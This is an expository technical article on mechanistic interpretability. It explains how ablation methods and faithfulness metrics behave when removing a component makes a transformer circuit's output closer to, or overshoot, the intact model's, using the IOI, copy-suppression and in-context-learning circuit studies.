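# When ablating a component brings a neural network's output closer to the original, and what this means for circuits as complete explanations

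## Circuits, ablation and how agreement is measured

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a trained neural network has learned. A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. Researchers test it by ablating (switching off) everything outside it and checking that the output stays close to the intact network's. Sometimes the output gets even closer when they ablate one more component, although that component was active in the intact network and affected its answer. Including a component that the network uses then seems to make the explanation worse. The cause may lie in the network, the ablation method or the measure of agreement.

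### The network as a running sum

The networks here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on every token position has one vector, the residual stream, and the layers change it only by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself: at any point it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the same thing as a running sum:

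r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), with r(0) = e

Here e is the embedding, r(i) is the stream after layer i, and a(i) and m(i) are what that layer's two halves add to the stream. The first half, attention, consists of several heads, each of which attends to some earlier positions and copies information from them into the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can switch off one head and leave the others running. The second half, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms each position separately.

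After the last layer, a matrix converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and a token whose logit is higher than another's by d is e^d times as probable.

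Each component adds a term to the residual stream, and that term can have either sign, so a component can lower the score of the right answer as well as raise it. Later components take the updated stream as input, so ablating an early head removes its own term and also changes the input to every component after it. Even for the last heads, ablation is not quite the same as subtracting a term from a sum, because a normalisation step rescales the stream before the network computes the logits.

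### The running example: indirect object identification

Much of the vocabulary of circuit research comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs a single narrow task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next token is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. The researchers generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

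They used the logit difference as the task score, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, the model's mean logit difference was 3.56, and it preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". However, the model gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%. The rest went to "John" and all the other tokens in the vocabulary, and the logit difference ignores tokens other than the two names.

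The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed finds the names in the sentence, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it, "went" |
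| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, through what the previous-token heads left at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject, "John" |
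| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but write in the opposite direction, lowering the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little in the intact model, and take over the copying if someone ablates the name movers |

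The first five classes are what one would expect of a mechanism for the task. Wang and colleagues also included two stranger classes in the circuit, although the negative name movers work against the right answer and the backup name movers do little until the regular name movers are ablated.

The experiments behind the IOI circuit all left the embeddings, normalisation steps and MLPs running, so the circuit is a set of attention heads working inside an otherwise intact network. In a preliminary test of the MLPs, the model still did the task well after losing any one except the first, but knocking out all the later MLPs together made it fail.

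### Circuits and the three replacement values

Researchers treat the network M as a computational graph. Its nodes are components such as heads, MLPs or single neurons, and its edges connect the output of one component to the input of another. A circuit C is a subgraph of M, and its complement is the rest of the graph.

Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. Wang and colleagues treated each pair of head and token position as a node, and their circuit includes 1.1% of these pairs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used edges instead in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, their algorithm, ACDC, kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that ablating a node alters what all later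 components receive from it, whereas ablating an edge alters the input of only one component.

A circuit can't run on its own because its components need input from the components outside it, which are called its complement. So researchers run the whole network with the complement ablated and treat the network's output as the circuit's output, C(x). Ablating a component means overwriting its output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Researchers commonly choose this value in one of three ways.

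**Zero ablation** sets a component's output to zero. This is the simplest choice, but zero is an arbitrary value for a component that usually outputs something else. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation and point out that later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset.

**Mean ablation** replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set. For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the same template, but with three unrelated names instead of two names with one repeated. An ablated head's output then still carries the information that a name belongs in a given position, but not which name.

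**Resample ablation** replaces a component's output with its output on another input, such as the same sentence with different names. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because the network does produce the inserted value, while zeros and means may be far from any value it normally produces.

Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference inputs, so the choice of replacement value partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues support this with experiments.

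### Gap, ratio and divergence

Let F(M) be the average task score of the intact network M, and F(C) that of the circuit C. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely its output matches M's, regardless of whether either is correct. When M's output is uncertain, a circuit with a confident output is less faithful, even if its answer is right.

The measure that Wang and colleagues used for the circuit as a whole is the gap

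|F(M) − F(C)|

which came to 0.46 for the IOI circuit, or 13% of 3.56. The circuit reached 87% of the model's score, so F(C) was about 3.10. A circuit with a score of 4.02 would have had exactly the same gap. The bars around the difference discard its sign, and with it the information that a circuit has overshot, that is, does the task more strongly than the network it is meant to explain. Since F is an average, a small gap is also compatible with large errors in both directions on single prompts.

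Many later studies prefer a ratio, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) defines as

f = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where ∅ is the empty circuit, the network with all its components ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond this baseline, and 1 means that it matches the intact network's score. Overshoot is now visible as a value above 1. It can be large: *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences that tempt the reader into a wrong first parse, reports a ratio of 0.20 for one circuit and 3.48 for another, averaged over examples.

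Whether 3.48 is a good result depends on what one wants from a circuit. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers use the word "faithfulness" for two goals. Some look for the components that help the network do the task, while others want every component that strongly affects the task, including those that hurt performance. Many studies search for components with one goal and score the circuit by the other.

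The benchmark therefore has two scores. Both start from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges up to all of them, and plot f against size k:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits overshoot f = 1, its CPR improves but its CMD worsens. CMD penalizes a circuit at 1.3 as much as one at 0.7, so it is better suited to judging whether a circuit explains the network, though it is still based only on the logit difference.

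The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output. If P(t) is the probability that the intact network gives to token t and Q(t) the probability under the circuit, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

with the sum running over the entire vocabulary. Conmy and colleagues average this over the prompts. KL divergence cannot be negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a circuit cannot earn a better score by being more certain of "Mary" than the network is.

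The measures can disagree. Suppose the vocabulary contained only the two names, the intact network had a logit difference of 3.56 on the prompt, and the empty circuit scored 0.

| Circuit's logit difference | Gap | Ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 (falls short) | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.0033 |
| 4.02 (overshoots) | 0.46 | 1.13 | 0.0025 |

The gap is the same for both circuits, while the ratio is above 1 for one and below 1 for the other. KL divergence is positive for both, with slightly different values, and does not by itself show the direction of the error. With a full vocabulary, a circuit could also lower the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount and so shift probability to "the" or "her". Its logit difference would still be 3.56, its gap 0 and its ratio 1, and only the KL divergence would show that the prediction had changed.

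The choice of metric has practical consequences when an algorithm searches for the circuit. Conmy and colleagues ran an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference on IOI, and the score of the shrinking subgraph ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, below and above the full model's score. They concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed of the metrics they had tried. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) pairs KL divergence with task accuracy, the share of prompts that the circuit gets right. Accuracy alone detects overshoot poorly, because once the circuit favours the right name, a larger logit difference doesn't change its accuracy.

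All of these measures compare outputs, but two networks can agree in their outputs while working differently inside. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked for completeness, meaning that the circuit contains every component the network uses for the behaviour, and minimality, meaning that it contains no components unnecessary for that behaviour.

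## When removing a component can bring the output closer

Researchers report three different findings in much the same words: the network "does better" with a component missing.

| Finding | What researchers ablate | What they compare the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Higher task score | One or a few components of the intact network | The intact network's score or accuracy on the task |
| Better agreement | One more component, in a network where others are already off | The intact network's output |
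| Overshoot | Everything outside a circuit | The intact network's task score |

Of the three findings, only better agreement means the output has moved closer to the original. The other two concern how strongly the network does the task, and if it does the task more strongly than the original network, its output has moved away from the original.

### Ablations that raise the task score

In an early example from machine translation, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed one attention head at a time in a trained English-to-French transformer. They tested the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder (the half that processes the source sentence). The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between a model's translation and a human one. Only 8 of the 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and for four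 of those the score rose, by 0.15 to 0.24 points. These gains are small but probably not all due to chance, since 96 tests at the paper's threshold of p < 0.01 should produce about one false positive.

Later gains are much larger, though some may be overstated. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removed single heads from four language models and tested each version on the same 500 mathematics problems. On counting and probability, one removal raised a model's accuracy by 16%. Part of that gain may be chance, because the head was the best of many and was picked using the same problems that measured the gain. In three of the models, removing a certain head in the first layer cut performance to near zero.

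Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, avoided this problem by choosing heads on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another. They zeroed each head in turn, shortlisted the ten whose removal helped most, tried all combinations of up to three of these, and chose the best one before the final test. Accuracy rose for all three models on all four benchmarks, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. At least 131 of the 1,000 test answers must have changed from wrong to right, so the ablated model improved by disagreeing with the intact one.

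Such gains don't last as more components are removed. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing a few heads gave a 15-billion-parameter model up to 271 more correct predictions on one task. In a 3-billion-parameter model, performance collapsed once 100 to 400 heads were zeroed, depending on the task and the choice of heads. The paper tentatively attributes the early gains to competition between circuits.

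Nguyen, Bair and Kolter use a toy model to show how training can leave a harmful head in place. The model has three heads and learns two tasks that share an input. Task A requires a weight of 0 on that input and task B a weight of w, but the model has to use the same weight for both. The best compromise is w/2, which leaves a squared error of w²/4 on each task. From 4/9 of random starting points, training puts the shared input into a head that carries nothing else important. Ablating that head reduces the error on task A to zero and quadruples the error on task B. The head is therefore harmful only on task A, and the intact network was already optimal for the two tasks together. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter do not claim that the same mechanism explains the gains in real language models.

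### Why the first ablation cannot improve agreement

Agreement is measured against the intact network's own output, so the intact network has a gap and a KL divergence of 0, the lowest possible value for both. The first ablation can therefore only leave agreement unchanged or make it worse, even if the ablated component was harmful to the task, as the SmolLM3 heads were to arithmetic.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of an ablation from the slope of the metric at the intact network, without performing the ablation. This doesn't work when the metric is KL divergence from the intact network's output. The divergence is at its minimum at the intact network, so its slope is zero in every direction and every component gets an estimated effect of zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) therefore used task-specific metrics in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

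An ablation can therefore bring the output closer to the original only if the two already differ. An earlier ablation must have caused an error, and the new one must offset part of it. Every circuit test creates this situation because it starts by ablating the components outside the circuit.

### The condition for improvement

The derivations from here on, and the example with its numbers, are this text's own except where a source is named.

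Let r be the amount by which the circuit falls short of the intact network:

r = F(M) − F(C)

A negative r means that the circuit overshoots. Let v be a component of the circuit and d its contribution there, so that ablating v changes the circuit's score by −d. The new shortfall is

F(M) − (F(C) − d) = r + d

The gap is the absolute value of the shortfall, so it shrinks exactly when |r + d| < |r|. Squaring both sides and cancelling r² gives

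d² + 2rd < 0, or d(d + 2r) < 0

This is true exactly when d and r have opposite signs and |d| is below 2|r|.

The signs determine whether the ablation pushes the score in the right direction, and the limit on size rules out pushing it too far. Suppose the circuit falls short by 2. Ablating a component with d = −1.5 leaves a gap of 0.5, and ablating one with d = −2 closes the gap. With d = −4, the circuit overshoots by 2, which is no improvement, and with d = −5 it overshoots by 3. If r = 0, no value of d satisfies the condition, which matches the earlier result about the first ablation.

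If a circuit's score is lower than the original network's, removing a component that lowers the score can bring the output closer. The same can happen when the score is too high and the removed component raises it, which means the component helps with the task. A researcher who sees agreement improve therefore can't conclude that the component was hurting performance on the task without also knowing whether the circuit's score was too low or too high.

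Conmy and colleagues ran into this problem when they had their search algorithm match the model's logit difference instead of minimising the KL divergence. Whenever the subgraph scored above the model, the algorithm discarded components it would have kept if the subgraph had scored below. The result then varied between runs and depended more on the order in which the algorithm tested components.

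### An example with three components

In a hypothetical network with three components, a and b raise the task score by 3 and 2, and n, an opposing component, lowers it by 1.5. Contributions add up, so the intact network scores 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5. An ablated component contributes nothing. There are only two possible answers, and the task score is the difference between their logits, which lets us calculate the KL divergence.

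| Components kept | Task score | Gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, n (intact) | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 5.0 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| a, n | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.113 |
| a | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.004 |

Suppose a researcher proposes the circuit {a, n}, which scores 1.5 and falls short by r = 2. Component n has d = −1.5, which is opposite in sign to r and smaller in size than 2r = 4, so removing n should bring the output closer to the original. Removing it raises the score to 3.0, reduces the gap from 2.0 to 0.5, and lowers the KL divergence from about 0.113 to 0.004.

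The circuit {a} agrees better with the network than {a, n} does, although it leaves out more of what the network uses. It omits b, which contributes +2, and n, which contributes −1.5, so the two omissions nearly cancel. On the ratio from the previous section it scores 0.86, about the same as the published circuit for indirect object identification. Ablating n alone in the intact network changes the score by 1.5, but someone who saw only these ratios might conclude that n plays no part in the behaviour.

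The other route to {a} passes through {a, b}. Ablating n first raises the task score, in the sense of Michel and colleagues, from 3.5 to 5.0. This makes {a, b} an overshooting circuit and worsens agreement, since the gap grows from 0 to 1.5. Now r = −1.5, and removing b, with d = +2, reduces the gap to 0.5. This second ablation improves agreement even though b helps with the task.

Starting from {a}, we cannot repair the circuit one component at a time, because restoring b alone widens the gap from 0.5 to 1.5 and restoring n alone widens it to 2.0. Only restoring both brings it to 0. This matters for algorithms that consider one component at each step and remove it if the measured agreement does not fall.

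The example also shows when overshoot is evidence of opposing components. If contributions are additive, the shortfall r equals the sum of the contributions that the circuit omits. An overshooting circuit has a negative r, so at least one omitted component must have a negative contribution. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) similarly explain faithfulness ratios above 1 in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. The model has heads with positive and negative contributions, and a circuit that doesn't reproduce the balance between them can have too much positive contribution. If contributions aren't additive, a circuit can overshoot even when no component, inside or outside the circuit, lowers the score of the intact network.

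### The same condition for the whole distribution

A similar condition holds for the KL divergence over the full vocabulary, as long as the errors are small.

Write p for the list of probabilities that the intact network assigns to the tokens, and e for the list of the circuit's logit errors, that is, its logits minus the intact network's. Then

KL ≈ ½ eᵀΣe, with Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) is the matrix with p along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This approximation is standard. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses it to measure small interventions and gives the remaining error as third-order, so halving e makes that error about eight times smaller. There is no term proportional to e itself because, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes, the KL divergence is at its minimum where nothing has changed.

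The expression eᵀΣe is the variance of the logit errors across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. If the circuit raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change. Small errors on tokens to which the network assigns very low probability add little to the variance.

Suppose that ablating v moves the logits by a further displacement g, so that the error becomes e + g. The approximate KL divergence is now

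½ (e + g)ᵀΣ(e + g) = ½ eᵀΣe + eᵀΣg + ½ gᵀΣg

The first term on the right is the old divergence, so the ablation helps exactly when the other two add up to less than zero:

eᵀΣg < −½ gᵀΣg

The left-hand side is the covariance between the existing error and the new displacement, again weighted by p. The quantity ½ gᵀΣg is the increase in this measure that the displacement would cause if it were the only error. The displacement therefore has to oppose the existing error strongly enough to outweigh that increase. With e = 0, the left-hand side is zero and the right-hand side cannot be positive, so the first ablation can't bring the output closer on this measure either.

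With only two tokens, eᵀΣe reduces to p(1 − p)r², where p is now the probability of the right answer, and the condition becomes the earlier one about d and r. The condition is harder to meet with a larger vocabulary, because the ablation must also avoid disturbing the other likely tokens.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, find the same kind of cross term when they change the parameters of two components of a language model together. The joint KL divergence is the sum of the two separate ones plus mixed terms, and the leading mixed term is a product of the two changes. They illustrate this with the function K(u, v) = (u + v)². Changing u or v alone increases K, but changing both by equal and opposite amounts leaves it at zero. The three-component network behaves the same way. Omitting b shifts the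 score by −2 and omitting n shifts it by +1.5. The squared shift from omitting both is 4 + 2.25 − 6 = 0.25, where −6 is the cross term.

Ablations often cause errors that are too large for the approximation. In the example, the approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.0036 for {a}, close to the exact 0.0042. For {a, n}, where the error is 2 logits, it gives 0.057, about half the exact value of 0.113. Also, when the intact network is confident, a shortfall in the score raises the exact KL divergence more than an equal overshoot does. Here, a shortfall of 2.0 gives the same KL divergence as an overshoot of almost 4.9. With F(M) held at 3.5 and the circuit's score at 1.5, ablating a component with a d of −5 would therefore widen the gap from 2 to 3 but still reduce the KL divergence.

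### Why contributions measured one at a time do not add up

Two problems make it hard to predict, from a single measurement of each component's contribution in the intact network, which removals will improve a circuit.

One is the cross term. KL divergences don't add up even when the contributions to the logits do. In the example, ablating b alone gives a KL divergence of 0.113, and ablating n alone gives 0.021. Ablating both gives 0.004, which is less than either alone and far less than their sum of 0.134.

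The other is that the contributions themselves change. Since an ablation also affects later components, a component's d depends on what else a researcher has ablated. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an exact formula for this dependence. Let Δ(A) be the change in the logits when one ablates the set of components A. For two components u and s, their interaction is whatever the individual effects leave unexplained:

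I(u, s) = Δ(u, s) − Δ(u) − Δ(s)

If s is already ablated, the effect of ablating u is Δ(u) + I(u, s). If a whole set S is already ablated, the effect is Δ(u) plus one interaction term for every non-empty subset of S. The number of terms doubles with each component added to S. If S is the 118 heads outside the circuit for indirect object identification, there are more than 10³⁵ terms. Ablating u while S is ablated measures their sum directly, so nobody has to calculate them separately.

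The interactions can be large. When Gong and colleagues ablated GPT-2 small's three name movers and eight backup name movers together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. A component's d can also change sign, so a head that lowers the score in the intact network may raise it within a circuit, or the reverse.

Studies of pruning also support this. Michel and colleagues could remove most heads of their translation model one at a time without a significant loss, but when they removed heads together, performance dropped sharply after about 20% had been removed. Removing heads in the order of their individual effects gave worse results than using an order based on gradients. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter warn that their own search can miss combinations of heads that help only when ablated together, because it first screens heads individually.

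To apply the condition, a researcher therefore has to measure d inside the circuit, with the complement already ablated. The researcher also has to remeasure both d and r after each further removal, because a removal that would have improved agreement one step earlier may now worsen it.

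## Components that push against the model's answer

When a circuit scores lower on a task than the intact network, ablating a component that lowers the score can bring the circuit's score closer to the network's. In the simplest case, the component also lowers the score in the intact network. Researchers have found such components in GPT-2 small and several newer models, and have worked out what some of them do.

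### The negative name movers

Wang and colleagues found two heads that push against the answer in the indirect object identification (IOI) task while looking for the heads that write it. They used path patching, which is resample ablation restricted to chosen routes through the network. They ran GPT-2 small on a prompt such as the one about Mary and John, and again on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then replaced what one head sends to the output in the first run with what it sends in the second. The replacement could reach the logits directly or through MLPs, but not through other attention heads, so the result measures the head's effect without any reaction from later heads.

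They repeated this for every head at the last position of the prompt. Patching the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) greatly reduced the logit difference, as expected of heads that copy "Mary" to the output. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

Wang and colleagues calculated a copy score to find out what heads 10.7 and 11.10 write. They took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, and multiplied it by the matrix that determines what a head writes when it attends to that position. They then converted the result to logits and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. For the name movers, the name was in the top five more than 95% of the time. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, they reversed the sign of the matrix to check whether the name was among the five tokens the head lowers most. The name was among those five in 98% of cases, compared with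 12% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge, which limits the loss when it is wrong. A language model is trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. Suppose that copying a name from earlier in the text gives the right token nine times in ten, and that there is only one other candidate. If the copying heads push the name's probability to 0.99, the average loss is 0.47. A component that brings it down to 0.90 cuts the loss to 0.33, although it makes the right answer less likely in nine cases out of ten. In every IOI prompt, the name that the name movers copy is the right answer, so hedging can only raise the loss on this task, even if it lowers the average loss on other text.

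### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary text instead of a single task. They used OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the data that GPT-2 was trained on, and found that the head mostly does one thing, in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
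2. The head attends from the current position back to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's logit, which leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary". Head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, the same operation as in the proverb, but here the copied token is correct. The two negative heads do not lower its logit enough to change the model's top prediction.

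McDougall and colleagues checked the mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens that the head lowers most. For 95.7%, when the model is predicting a token, the head gives its highest attention score to that same token in the context. These calculations use idealised inputs, which leave out some of the information that affects the head's attention on real text.

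The main test was an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. It keeps the head's output only from earlier tokens that the model is already predicting strongly, namely the top 5%, and only the part of that output that lowers those tokens' own logits. If D is the average KL divergence from the intact model, the share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

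1 − D(copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect mean-ablated)

This came to 76.9%, but the figure depends on how one measures the effect. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% of the absolute change in loss, where gains on some tokens don't cancel losses on others. The ablation is also fairly permissive, since its two halves recovered more than 50% of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers, though never as much as for head 10.7.

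The head is useful overall, since ablating it raises the model's average loss on OpenWebText, mostly through the loss of its direct effect on the logits. Head 10.7 spreads out the model's predictions, whereas most heads concentrate them. Removing its direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits the guess about hedging, though McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect rather than the reason the head formed.

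Head 10.7 helps on average, but it worsens the prediction on almost as many tokens as it improves it, and much of its average benefit comes from a small number of large gains. Most heads in the last three layers, not only negative heads, have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. For heads 8.10 and 9.5 the share is more than half, although both help on average. Almost any late head therefore opposes the model's answer on some prompts. Head 10.7 stands out on a task like IOI because the copied token is always correct and the head's effect always has the same sign.

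### The brakes in a circuit for in-context learning

The fullest recent case comes from the preprint *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which traces how language models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. Each prompt lists short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and ends with an unlabelled sentence. Since "foo" doesn't normally mean "pleasant", the model must learn the rule from the prompt. The study covers the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

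The task score, called the margin, is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). When each label is a single token, the margin equals the logit difference.

In Qwen3-4B, heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the position of the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads attend to the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. Heads in the last six layers turn the result into logits. Twenty-four heads in layers 22 to 34, which Gao and Gao call "brakes", counteract this process by lowering the score of the most recent label.

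Gao and Gao used mean ablation, averaging over the set of prompts. They chose each group of heads on one sample of prompts, tested it on a fresh sample, and compared it with the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Model | Heads ablated | Change in margin (nats) | Change for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 |
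| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 readers | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 brakes | +1.90 | +0.12 |

Ablating the components that push against the model's answer nearly triples Qwen's margin. The 95% interval for the increase is 0.88 to 1.88 nats for Qwen and 1.12 to 2.67 nats for Llama, so ablation raises the margin in both models, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

Each brake has a weak effect on its own. Ablating the strongest one in Qwen, head 31.30, raises the margin by 0.13 nats. When Gao and Gao tested 288 heads in Llama's upper layers one at a time, none moved the margin by more than 0.12, and 271 moved it by no more than 0.03. Only 17 heads had larger effects, so at least 7 of Llama's 24 brakes were among the 271. A researcher who kept only heads with a clear individual effect would have discarded those brakes, although the 24 as a group affect the margin more than any other group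 in the table.

The brakes correct a bias towards recent examples. The readers attend more to labels near the end of the prompt, and without the brakes the model tends to give whichever label came last. Removing the brakes can therefore raise the average margin while making answers worse on prompts where the last label is wrong. Like copy suppression, the brakes are useful even though they lower the average task score.

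Their effect can also change sign with the task. Gao and Gao ran prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and again with the two labels swapped. They split the margin into R, the part that follows the examples, and P, the part that follows the meaning of the words. The margin is R + P with natural labels and R − P with swapped ones. Some heads reduce P, which lowers the margin on natural labels and raises it on swapped ones. In Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the individual effects of these heads on P add up to 1.7, 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0 nats. The margin on swapped labels also rises, from −0.03 in the smallest model to 1.05 in the largest. Whether such a head counts as opposing therefore depends on which prompts a researcher uses to define the behaviour.

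### How the replacement value changed the result

To test the circuit as a whole, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had named and replaced the outputs of all the others, but only at the last position. Earlier positions ran as in the intact model, so the test covers how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

The result depended heavily on the replacement value. Gao and Gao first used the average output on natural text, which made the test useless because the margin ended between −0.79 and −0.88 nats whether they kept the named heads, a random set of the same size or no heads at all. This average was 2.5 times further from the replaced heads' actual output than the mean over the task's own prompts was. They conclude that replacing about a thousand heads this way gives the later layers an input unlike anything they normally receive.

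They then took replacement values from the task's own prompts, but at first made the subtler mistake of mixing prompts with different labels. Their data contain every prompt twice, once with each of two pairs of labels. In the resampled version, the inserted outputs came from the same sentences with the other pair of labels, so they still carried information about the right answer. On labels such as "foo" and "bar", a circuit of 79 heads scored 0.49 nats above the intact model's margin with these values, and 0.28 nats below it when the values came from different prompts with the same labels.

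### A complete circuit that overshoots

The intact model's margin was 0.55 nats on the symbol labels ("foo" and "bar") and 1.14 on rarer made-up words. With the corrected replacement values, the 79 heads fell short of these margins by 0.28 and 0.47 nats. Gao and Gao later added 110 readers and brakes that they had found using meaningful labels, and the resulting circuit of 189 heads overshot the margins by 0.89 and 1.26 nats.

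The table shows how far each circuit's margin is above or below the intact model's when the outputs of heads outside the circuit come from resampled prompts. It includes the final circuits for the other two models. The last column is this report's calculation from the paper's figures.

| Circuit | Labels | Circuit minus intact | Random heads minus intact | Closer to intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
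| Qwen3-4B, 79 heads | symbol | −0.28 | −0.65 | circuit |
| Qwen3-4B, 79 heads | rare | −0.47 | −0.98 | circuit |
| Qwen3-4B, 189 heads | symbol | +0.89 | −0.64 | random heads |
| Qwen3-4B, 189 heads | rare | +1.26 | −0.98 | random heads |
| SmolLM3-3B, 122 heads | symbol | +0.87 | −0.71 | random heads |
| SmolLM3-3B, 122 heads | rare | +1.01 | −1.11 | circuit |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 163 heads | symbol | +0.03 | −0.26 | circuit |
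| Llama-3.2-3B, 163 heads | rare | +0.75 | −0.71 | random heads |

The 189-head circuit has the best task score of the Qwen circuits, but its margin is the furthest from the intact model's, and further than that of the random heads on both kinds of label. In each of the other two models, the circuit's margin is closer than the random heads' on one kind of label and further on the other, sometimes by a small amount.

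The faithfulness ratio leads to the same conclusion. If the run with no heads kept is used as the empty circuit, the 79-head circuit has a ratio of 0.59 on symbol labels and 0.51 on rare ones, while the 189-head circuit has a ratio of about 2.3 on both. KL divergence is also lower for the random heads, at least in a rough calculation that treats the average margins as if they came from a single prompt with two possible labels. On symbol labels it is 0.083 for the 189 heads and 0.050 for the random ones, and on rare labels it is 0.115 and 0.101.

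The random heads are still not a better explanation, because with them the model has almost no preference for the right label. The margin is about −0.1 on symbol labels and 0.2 on rare ones. The 189 heads do perform the task, but with a margin more than twice the intact model's. Distance from the intact margin doesn't capture this difference because it ignores whether the margin is too small or too large.

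Gao and Gao call the 189-head circuit complete, within the layers where the mechanism operates, because the heads outside it no longer help. They ablated these remaining heads one group of layers at a time. Ablating those in layers 20 to 27 raised the margin by 0.40 nats on symbol labels and 0.99 on rare labels, and ablating those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. Ablating those in layers 0 to 19 lowered the margin by 0.07 and 0.17, but Gao and Gao treat what those layers do at the last position as the circuit's input.

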